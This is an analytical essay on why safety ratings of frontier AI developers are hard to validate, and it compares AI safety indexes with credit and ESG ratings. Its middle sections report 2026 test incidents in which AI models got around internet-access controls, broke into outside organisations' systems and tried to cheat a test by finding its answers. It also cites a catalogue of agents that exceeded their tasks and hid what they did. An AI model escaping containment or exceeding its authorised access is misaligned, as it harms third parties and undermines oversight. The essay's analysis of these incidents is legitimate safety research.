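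The AI record is weaker evidence of safety than this suggests, because the firm-years are not independent. Developers use similar training methods, buy chips from the same few suppliers and recruit from one another. They also share contractors, so one contractor's mistake can affect several of them at once. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, regards breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue. If the nine companies shared every cause of catastrophe, so that in any year either all of them were safe or none was, three years would count as three observations instead of 27. Three observations could not rule out an annual risk of 63 percent.

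The companies' models are also changing quickly, so a year without misuse of the 2024 models provides little evidence about models that can do far more. Bond raters, by contrast, can learn something about next year's borrowers from those of 1995, because companies that run out of cash still fail in much the same way.

Lenders can learn from defaults and carry on lending, as most did after the 2024 defaults, which involved 227 billion dollars of debt. A rater of catastrophic risk would have to wait for the event that the rating is meant to prevent, and if the rating worked, that event would never happen. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), sponsors of state AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, don't want to wait for a catastrophe either. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, they call on developers to agree at once on a pace of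 development that third parties can verify, and they cite the intrusions that AI agents carried out during testing that year as a "warning shot".

### Near misses as a substitute

These intrusions are the best candidates so far for precursor events, smaller failures thought to share causes with a catastrophe. Other dangerous industries lean heavily on near misses, and nuclear operators even send teams to review one another's plants. But to get from precursors to the risk of a catastrophe, a rater needs a second number:

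$$R_{\text{catastrophe}} = R_{\text{precursor}} \times q$$

Here $R_{\text{precursor}}$ is the number of precursors a year and $q$ is the share that would turn into a catastrophe. With ten precursors a year, a $q$ of 1 in 100 means one catastrophe a decade, and a $q$ of 1 in 100,000 means one every 10,000 years. Nobody knows $q$ for AI agents that break into computer systems. A rater could still use precursors to rank companies if $q$ were the same for all of them and the count of precursors were fair. The events of 2026 are a good test of whether the count can be fair.

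OpenAI's case was the largest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in an internal test of hacking ability got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The models were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. A team inside OpenAI had seen some of the same behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how far it had gone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

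Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs affected three organisations. Irregular provided the test environment. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

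Google and Meta also used Irregular. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords and using others it found online, and that Google says the model stopped each time it identified the system as real. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta's model exploited a weakness in an outside service and changed something in a company's internal systems. Meta has not named the company or explained the change.

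| Developer | Earliest known event | Developer learned of the intrusions | Public disclosure by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May (internet access), July (Hugging Face) | 19–20 July, after its own security alert | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| Meta | Date unclear | Late July, by Irregular's account | August, after a press report |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September, after press enquiries |

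A ranking of the four companies by disclosed intrusions on 31 July would have put Google and Meta joint first, with none. In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as having been one of the only labs without a disclosed lapse, though its intrusions were by then four months old. Google's explanation, according to Yeni Şafak, was that the intrusions had caused no damage and resembled the work of friendly hackers who report weaknesses for a reward. That argument might be reasonable for a single harmless intrusion, but a rater can't compare companies that each decide which intrusions to disclose.

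The discoveries also depended on one another. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July, according to a statement included in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google may well have learned what its own model had done in May only because OpenAI's models had attacked a company that noticed. The FLI reviewers could not have known about any of this because their evidence cut-off was 3 June, although the first Anthropic intrusion and all three of Google's had already happened by then.

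### Why a count cannot rank companies

The number of incidents that the public hears about is the product of four things:

$$\text{reported incidents} = N \times p \times d \times s$$

$N$ is the number of test runs in which something could go wrong, and $p$ is the chance that it does in any one run. The company or someone else detects a share $d$ of the incidents, and the company discloses a share $s$ of those. Only $p$ depends much on how safe the models and their controls are.

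One hypothetical developer has five incidents in 100,000 runs, finds all five and publishes them. Another has ten incidents in 20,000 runs, finds three and publishes one. The public record shows five incidents for the first developer and one for the second, although the second developer's models cause incidents at ten times the rate (50 per 100,000 runs, compared with 5).

Of the four real companies, only Anthropic gives the number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But some of the 141,006 runs took place in other environments, so the rate where the internet was open by mistake must have been higher, and the published figures don't show by how much. Four of the six runs also involved the same fictional scenario and the same outside company, so there were only three separate incidents. A count of three is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8.

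It isn't obvious what to count. Anthropic's case could be counted as one misunderstanding, three incidents, three organisations or six runs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, covers all of it in one record dated 1 September. A researcher who counted entries by date would therefore find one event in September instead of three between April and July. OpenAI's total could be one, for Hugging Face. It could also exceed 100, the number of organisations that, according to Tom's Guide, OpenAI had notified by late September because its models might have bypassed the organisations' controls or otherwise affected their websites. No other developer has published a review that broad, so nobody knows what one would find at other companies.

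Severity is no easier to score. OpenAI's models found their own way out of a closed environment, while the models in the other three cases used access that people had left open. That difference seems important, and it seems to count against OpenAI. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and this did not make it stop, while a newer test model did stop. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three isolated incidents. If newer models do behave better, a company's record may depend heavily on which of its models happened to be tested.

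The four companies with acknowledged intrusions in Tom's Guide's list, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are also the top four in FLI's July Index. If intrusions were unrelated to grades, this would happen by chance one time in 126. The overlap is probably because these companies have more capable models and test them harder for hacking ability, and because journalists watch them more closely. A developer that never ran such tests would have no intrusions on record.

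Penalising companies for each incident would make this worse. A company that expects to lose marks for the incidents it finds has a reason not to do searches such as a review of 141,006 transcripts. In September, OpenAI published a new incident-reporting policy and six previously unreported examples of misbehaviour, so its count rose because it had become more open. The Future of Life Institute partly avoids the problem because its indicator on major incidents assesses how a company handles them, but a company can only show a good response to an incident that people know about.

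### What precursors are good for

Incidents are more useful for finding out what went wrong inside a company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which so far lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it hid. In 25 of them the agent did some of both. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the total doesn't show how often such incidents happen. Some of the Irregular intrusions might not qualify for the catalogue, because the models had instructions to break into something and mostly believed they were still inside the exercise.

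METR wants companies to log such events systematically and to investigate the most serious ones for the motives behind the behaviour and the training that produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct the investigations or at least check them. The findings can tell a rater which questions to ask of every developer, including those with no known incidents. One obvious question, given OpenAI's trouble in May and July, is whether a team that sees an agent get onto the internet has a duty to tell the people who can stop the tests. Another, given Anthropic's incidents, is whether anyone routinely reads test transcripts. Anthropic found its incidents within two days of starting to look, and the earliest was about three months old. A developer can answer both questions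 before anything goes wrong, without a count of incidents.

A rater can also measure some protections directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, does this for four models by running the same attacks against each model's safeguards under the same conditions. This removes the differences in exposure and disclosure, but FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

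### Process, not probability

A grade built from evidence like this can support a claim about how well a company looks for danger and responds to it, but not about how likely the company is to cause a disaster. S&P can attach an average default rate of 2.93 percent to a B because it has tracked the defaults of thousands of B-rated companies. No such figure exists for FLI's C+, so nobody can say whether a company with a C+ is half as dangerous as one with a D+, a tenth as dangerous, or more dangerous.

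A company with a better safety grade could easily be more dangerous than one with a worse grade, because risk depends on what a company's models can do as well as on its precautions. Suppose one developer's models would carry ten times the risk of another's if neither took any precautions. If the first developer's precautions remove 80 percent of its risk and the second takes none, the first still carries twice the risk of the second, though it deserves the better grade for its process. Anthropic's C+ and Mistral's F may be an example of this, and a government that used the grades to decide which company to inspect first could choose the less dangerous one.

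Defenders of process grades can argue that some precautions are worth having even without proof that they work. For example, a company does not need a record of catastrophes to know that it should check whether a test environment is connected to the internet before telling a model to start hacking. This argument is good for specific precautions with an obvious mechanism, but weaker for general ones, such as a safety committee or a long policy document. KLD's strengths show that sensible-looking programmes can fail to predict anything. A rater who takes the argument seriously would give more credit for a control that somebody has seen working than for one that exists only on paper.

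Raters could also make forecasts that can be checked within months. A reviewer might estimate the chance that an independent team will get past a company's safeguards within a month of a model's release, or that a review of the company's test logs will uncover another intrusion. A few years of these forecasts would show which reviewers have good judgement about AI developers, but $q$, the share of such failures that would end in catastrophe, would still be unknown.

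## Disclosure and disagreement between raters

Without a record of outcomes, about the only way to check a rater's grades is to compare them with another rater's. Researchers who did this for ESG ratings found that raters often disagree about the same company. ESG raters also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. AI safety ratings share both problems.

### How far ESG raters disagree

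*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six ESG raters, including MSCI, S&P Global and Sustainalytics, gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

Another rater could score a company in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average. The raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for the environment. This should worry AI raters, because much of what they grade is governance, such as who can stop a release and who checks the people who decide.

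Berg and colleagues give two reasons why credit rating agencies agree with each other much more than ESG raters do. Creditworthiness has a clearer meaning than ESG performance, which depends on values that differ between people and change over time. Financial reporting standards have also converged over the past century, while companies still have wide discretion over what they report on ESG. Rating frontier AI developers is similar to rating ESG performance in both respects.

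### Scope, measurement and weight

Two raters can disagree because they cover different topics (scope), use different evidence for the same topic (measurement), or give the topics different weights in the total (weight). Suppose four raters score one company out of 100. The company has low staff turnover, but former employees have often sued it, and it lobbies aggressively.

| Rater | Evidence on labour practices | Labour score | Lobbying score | Weights | Total |
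|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff turnover | 80 | 20 | 50/50 | 50 |
| B | Staff turnover | 80 | Not covered | 100/0 | 80 |
| C | Court cases | 40 | 20 | 50/50 | 30 |
| D | Staff turnover | 80 | 20 | 75/25 | 65 |

Rater B differs from rater A only in scope, C only in measurement, and D only in weight. The company's total ranges from 30 to 80 across the four raters, even though none of them has made a mistake.

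Real raters differ in all these ways at once. To separate the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and lobbying. They then used regression to estimate how each rater turned its category scores into a total, and calculated how much of the disagreement came from each cause. Measurement accounted for 56 percent, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent.

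The split depends partly on how alike two indicators must be to count as covering the same topic. If only identical indicators had counted, the raters would have had no topics in common and all the disagreement would have been about scope. But a different set of categories gave similar results, and so did data from 2017.

These findings suggest that arguing about weights is mostly a waste of time, and the top of the FLI Index seems to support this. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest grades in all six domains, so no choice of domain weights could lift any of the other six companies above them. Weights do matter lower in the table. For example, Z.ai ranked below Meta overall but beat it in Current Harms, and would overtake it if that domain had enough weight.

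Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This "rater effect" explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores, even after they controlled for company and category. The same three companies may lead all of FLI's domains because they are better in every domain, or because reviewers who admire a company's research tend to think well of its governance too. Outsiders would need the confidential individual grades to test which explanation is right.

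### How SaferAI grades a safety framework

SaferAI rates only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to twelve companies that published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept for each kind of danger.

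A criterion that the framework does not mention scores 0 percent. Partial coverage scores 25, decent coverage with important gaps scores 50, and an exemplary commitment scores 100. "We will" earns more than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight, so Anthropic's scores of 26 for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance give:

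$$\frac{26+21+41+49}{4} \approx 34$$

That was the highest score. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion:

$$\text{peer ceiling} = \sum_{k=1}^{65} w_k \max_i s_{ik}$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is company $i$'s score on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's share of the total. The result is 54 percent, three times the median. This is evidence against the complaint that the standard is unrealistic, because every commitment needed to reach 54 percent has already been put in writing by at least one company. It doesn't show whether a single company could keep them all at once. The remaining 46 points require commitments that no company in the group has made.

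Scoring these documents still takes judgement. An earlier scheme, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), warned that many of its criteria were hard to measure objectively and that scores might be inconsistent as a result. SaferAI had other researchers review every score, and it published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 (12 companies times 65 criteria). A company can therefore find the exact judgement it disputes, which it can't do with FLI's averages. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

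### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose about their models, from the data and computing power that go into them to how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney got 14 each. The average fell from 58 the year before to about 40.

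The index had new indicators and new companies in 2025, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index does not claim to measure safety. A company could get full marks for describing in detail how it trained a dangerous model.

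### Do the three AI raters agree?

Five companies appear in all three ratings. The table gives each one's score, with its rank among the five in brackets.

| Company | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 34% (1) | Middle group (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 33% (2) | Middle group (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 20% (4) | Middle group (2) |
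| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 21% (3) | Middle group (4) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5) | 16% (5) | 14 points (5) |

The middle group of the Transparency Index had seven companies and averaged 36 points. Wan and colleagues appear to list them from highest to lowest, and the ranks here follow that order. They score Google as a whole, and the table treats that score as Google DeepMind's.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other:

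$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a company's two ranks and $n$ is the number of companies. FLI and SaferAI differ by one place on Google DeepMind and by one on Meta, so the squared differences add up to 2:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

FLI and SaferAI have only the original five companies in common. The Transparency Index covers those five too. It also shares Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral with FLI, for a total of eight, and Amazon with SaferAI, for a total of six.

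| Pair of raters | Sum of $d^2$, same five companies | Correlation | All shared companies | Sum of $d^2$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | 2 | 0.90 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| FLI and Transparency Index | 2 | 0.90 | 8 | 18 | 0.79 |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.70 | 6 | 16 | 0.54 |

AI raters appear to agree more than ESG raters do, but with so few companies to compare, the margins of error are very wide and one company can change the result. All three raters put xAI last, and excluding it lowers the correlation between SaferAI and the Transparency Index from 0.7 across five companies to 0.4 across four.

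DeepSeek also has a large effect on the correlation. Among the eight companies that both indexes rate, FLI ranks it seventh and the Transparency Index ranks it fourth. That disagreement accounts for 9 of the 18 points of squared rank difference, and without DeepSeek the correlation would be 0.93. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the indexes differ in scope. A developer can describe how it built its model without having any policy for dangerous models, and FLI gives DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks.

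### Agreement that is partly built in

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI are not independent raters. FLI uses SaferAI's four groups of criteria as the four indicators of its Safety Frameworks domain. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings for use in FLI's grading sheets, though FLI's reviewers did the scoring themselves. The domain counts for a sixth of FLI's total score, so some of the agreement between the two raters comes from shared inputs. How much cannot be determined from the correlations, because FLI's scores agree equally well with the Transparency Index on the same five companies.

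The overlap allows a useful comparison, because two groups graded much the same material under the same headings. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference from FLI to scope, since FLI also counts research and other things outside the framework. That would explain the overall ranks, but not why FLI's reviewers also put Google DeepMind ahead in the Safety Frameworks domain alone, with a C to Meta's C-. The timing also differs, and SaferAI's paper scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. But Meta's framework became more detailed between FLI's last two editions, which should have helped Meta. The remaining explanation is that the graders valued different things. SaferAI marks Google DeepMind down for phrases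 that leave it free to do nothing, and FLI's reviewers may have minded these less.

The two raters disagree much more about how good the frameworks are than about which is better. FLI gave Anthropic's a B-, or 2.7 out of 4.3, while SaferAI gave it 34 percent. Depending on which grade they saw, readers might think Anthropic had a decent policy with some flaws or had barely started. A rank correlation does not measure this kind of disagreement at all, yet with so few companies to compare, the absolute grade is the most useful part of a rating.

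FLI and SaferAI agree more closely in their advice. FLI wants measurable danger thresholds, and SaferAI gives all twelve companies less than 25 percent for defining how much risk they will accept. FLI tells Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. SaferAI's median score for having such an officer is 0, and seven of its twelve companies score 0 on internal audit. A manager could therefore try to satisfy both raters at once. Berg and colleagues worry that conflicting ESG ratings leave companies unsure which improvements will be rewarded, so they make fewer. This seems a smaller danger for AI developers so far, though the raters agree partly because of their shared criteria.

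Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every ESG rater use the same method to remove disagreement, because it would fix an imperfect measure in place and give companies a stable target to manipulate. They think noisy ratings can still carry information, particularly about share returns. AI raters have no equivalent of share returns to test against, so if they all used the same wrong method, nothing would reveal the error. The case for keeping several methods is therefore, if anything, stronger for AI.

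### How a silent company and a talkative one would score

All three AI raters depend largely on what companies choose to disclose, and this can make them agree for a bad reason. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of three things:

$$S_r = C + D + E_r$$

Suppose rater $r$'s score for a company is $C + D + E_r$, where $C$ is how careful the company is, $D$ is how much it discloses and $E_r$ is the rater's own error. Suppose too that care and disclosure vary equally between companies and are unrelated. If two raters' scores then correlate at 0.9, each rater's scores correlate with care at only 0.67. Adding more raters of the same kind would barely help, because averaging their scores reduces $E_r$ but not $D$.

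The Future of Life Institute has to take companies' official reports as truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It adds that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

Two imaginary companies show how disclosure can affect grades in FLI's system. The first deserves a B (3.0 points) in all six domains but publishes almost nothing and ignores the survey. Reviewers can see how its released models do on public benchmarks, so they give it a B in Current Harms. They have little to go on in the other five domains and give it a D- (0.7) in each. The second company publishes an impressive framework and answers every question but follows hardly any of its own rules. If the reviewers believe it, it gets a B in those five domains and an F in Current Harms, where its models do badly.

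$$S_{\text{silent}} = \frac{3.0 + 5(0.7)}{6} \approx 1.08 \qquad S_{\text{talkative}} = \frac{5(3.0) + 0}{6} = 2.5$$

The silent company gets a D and the talkative one a C+. In July, the talkative company would have come second, ahead of OpenAI.

SaferAI would treat the silent company differently, giving it no score, because it rates only companies that have published a framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, Mistral and Z.ai both promised in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment. They were not ranked, while xAI published a weak framework and scored 16 percent. A company that cared only about avoiding a bad score from SaferAI would do best not to publish a framework, even if it had promised to.

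The example is exaggerated, because FLI's reviewers do not believe everything they read. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonably good on paper, but the reviewers also considered the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and told it to bring its culture into line with its policy. FLI's staff draw on investigative journalism for such evidence, but journalists can't cover every practice at every company, and they can't easily discover that a secretive company is more careful than it looks.

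Stelling and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without the customary report on the model's tests and risks. For the opposite error, they cite a 2022 research paper in which Anthropic described open-ended attempts to find unknown dangers in its models. If Anthropic's framework omits this practice, SaferAI can't tell whether the company still does it or dropped it years ago, and gives no credit.

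Checking companies' claims corrects only one of these errors. Let $p$ be the share of recommended practices that a company follows, $d$ the share of those that it discloses, and $f$ the share of the practices it lacks but claims to have. A rater who believes everything will credit it with

$$\text{credited practices} = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

A company that follows 90 percent of the practices and discloses a fifth of those gets credit for 18 percent. A second company that follows 20 percent, discloses all of those and falsely claims four-fifths of the rest gets credit for 84 percent. If an auditor exposes every false claim, the second company drops to 20 percent but still scores above the first, which follows more than four times as many practices. The auditor would also have to look for practices that companies follow without disclosing them to rank the two correctly.

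### When disclosure deserves the points

There is a good argument that the silent company has earned its low score, because disclosure is itself a safety practice. If a developer publishes how it tests for biological dangers, an outside expert may notice a test that is too easy. Competitors can copy a good safeguard they can read about. Outsiders can also notice when a company weakens a commitment, but only if they know what it was. FLI's reviewers could object when four leading developers retreated from their promises to pause because those promises had been published.

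SaferAI relies on a version of this argument. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong but undocumented practices may score below one with weaker but better documented practices. They say they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly, so that others can hold the companies to account.

Readers may reasonably suspect a company that says nothing about its safeguards, because a company with excellent ones would usually gain by describing them. This inference is weaker where lawyers see a risk in every commitment. California can fine large developers up to 1 million dollars for violating their own frameworks, which gives even a careful company a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

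The argument fails when publication would itself do harm. A developer that explained exactly how it protects its models from theft would be helping thieves. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess spending on this kind of security because companies rarely disclose their spending, so it looks at how companies assess the cyber risks of their models instead. This is a reasonable substitute, but a company could be excellent at testing whether its model can hack and still do little to prevent the model from being copied.

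It also doesn't justify giving credit for statements that nobody can check. A published test result may let an outsider find a mistake, especially if the company describes the method well enough for others to repeat it. An outsider can't find a mistake in a statement that the company "takes safety seriously" or in a promise to stop at a threshold the company can redefine. Wan and colleagues found that most developers publish many evaluations but often don't describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. Giving points for the number of evaluations would reward developers for this practice.

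The argument also fails when readers treat the total score as a measure of how careful a company is. Disclosure may deserve some points, but not enough to put a careless company above a careful one. Scores can rise a long way when companies disclose more. The Transparency Index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after its organisers asked companies to submit their own reports. Wan and colleagues credit much of the gain to newly published information, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This was a success for a transparency index, but a 21-point rise in a safety index for the same reason would not show that the models had become safer.

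### Scoring what nobody knows

Raters could deal with much of this by scoring missing evidence separately from bad practice. At present, a company that has no whistleblowing channel and a company that has not said whether it has one may get the same mark. A rater could instead publish a range, counting every unknown practice as absent for the lower figure and as perfect for the upper one. Suppose two companies each average 60 percent on the indicators for which there is evidence. If the evidence covers 90 percent of the indicators for one company and 40 percent for the other, the ranges are:

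| Company | Indicators with evidence | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 54% | 64% |
| Secretive | 40% | 24% | 84% |

The secretive company could be much better or much worse than the open one, and a single number would not show this. Companies would probably dislike being given a wide range, so they would still have a reason to disclose. The method would need a rule that vague claims don't count as evidence, or a company could narrow its range with empty statements.

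Raters can also ask for details that are harder to fake. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to specify their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator. A company that pays a friendly firm to test its model can still report outside testing, but it would have to lie about the relationship to present the firm as independent.

Some evidence does not depend on the company's honesty. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that tests how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a test of whether the refusals hold up against common tricks. A company with good safeguards can do well on it without disclosing anything, and no company can improve its result by writing a longer policy. But the index measures only one kind of safety.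 It doesn't show who can stop a release or whether the company ignores warnings from its own staff, and a rater usually has to learn those things from the company or from someone inside it.

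## Grades that go out of date as policies and models change

A rater with honest evidence can still publish a wrong grade if the company has changed since the evidence came in. ESG raters deal with this through scheduled reviews and updates between them. MSCI usually reviews each company in depth about once a year and watches the news in between, so an oil spill or a fraud case can change a grade before the next review. Non-profit rankings tend to be slower, and the Access to Medicine Index comes out roughly every two years.

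These schedules suit what the raters measure, which changes slowly. A steelmaker's emissions depend on furnaces that last for decades, and a drug company can't build a factory in Kenya in a month. Most companies also publish their figures once a year, so a rater who looked every month would find little new. But a frontier AI developer can rewrite its safety framework as soon as its leaders agree on new wording.

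### Eight versions in under three years

The dated change log that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its Responsible Scaling Policy makes the pace easy to measure.

| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | n/a | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research |
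| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Fewer kinds of insider that security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite, without the pledge to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More oversight by a trust that helps govern the company |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons |

Four of the eight versions appeared between the last two editions of the FLI Index, which came out 217 days apart, on 2 December 2025 and 7 July 2026. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the July grades were already 34 days behind when it published them. If the next edition takes as long as the last, it will appear in February 2027, and the evidence behind the July grades will by then be 251 days old. Averaged over the whole period, a reader sees evidence of this age:

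$$\text{average age} = \text{lag} + \frac{\text{gap}}{2} = 34 + \frac{217}{2} \approx 143 \text{ days}$$

Up to May 2026, Anthropic revised its policy about once every 140 days. Suppose it continues at that rate, at random moments. The chance that somebody who opens the Index on a random day finds a grade based on a superseded version is

$$P = 1 - \frac{e^{-\lambda L} - e^{-\lambda (L+T)}}{\lambda T}$$

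Here $\lambda$ is the number of revisions per day (1/140), $L$ is the lag of 34 days and $T$ is the gap of 217 days. The result is about 60 percent, compared with about 7 percent for a policy that a company rewrites once every five years.

Most of Anthropic's revisions were too small to change a grade, and its total score has barely changed over three editions. An old grade is therefore probably still a decent guide to which developers take more care, but it is much less reliable for finding out what a particular company currently promises.

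### What happened after 3 June

Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute describes the episode in the introduction to its July report, so a reader could easily assume that the grades account for it, but the evidence the institute gave its reviewers stopped on 3 June.

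The test intrusions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all became public between July and September. In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees. Anthropic also activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy that month, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

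On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks, and it may extend the delay in January. News reports disagree about what it delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the model's training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. A rater would need to know which is right, because a company that delays only the release can keep using the model internally.

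Some of these events would probably raise a company's grade and others would lower it, so readers can't correct for the age of the July grades by marking every company down a little.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

A grade can become wrong because the company rewrites its policy, stops following it, or builds models that the policy no longer fits. The main example of rewriting is companies weakening their pledges to pause.

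Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement. Anthropic now commits to a modest set of safeguards whatever its competitors do, including its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, and recommends a more demanding set to the whole industry. Anthropic had said it would protect models from theft by foreign states on its own once they reached a higher level of capability, but this is now one of its recommendations to the industry.

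The old pledge was weaker than it looked because it always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their comparison of the two texts for the Centre for the Governance of AI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. A careful rater would have given the pledge less credit from that point, 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

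When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, it explained that it had rewritten the policy partly because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Williams and Freund add that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so forces it to stop work.

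Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, disliked the change at first but came to think it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not honor. If they are right, the earlier grades were too generous, because they gave credit for a pledge that Anthropic was unlikely to keep when first tested.

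Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could not continue developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its own precautions do less good once a competitor's unprotected model is available. It promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly.

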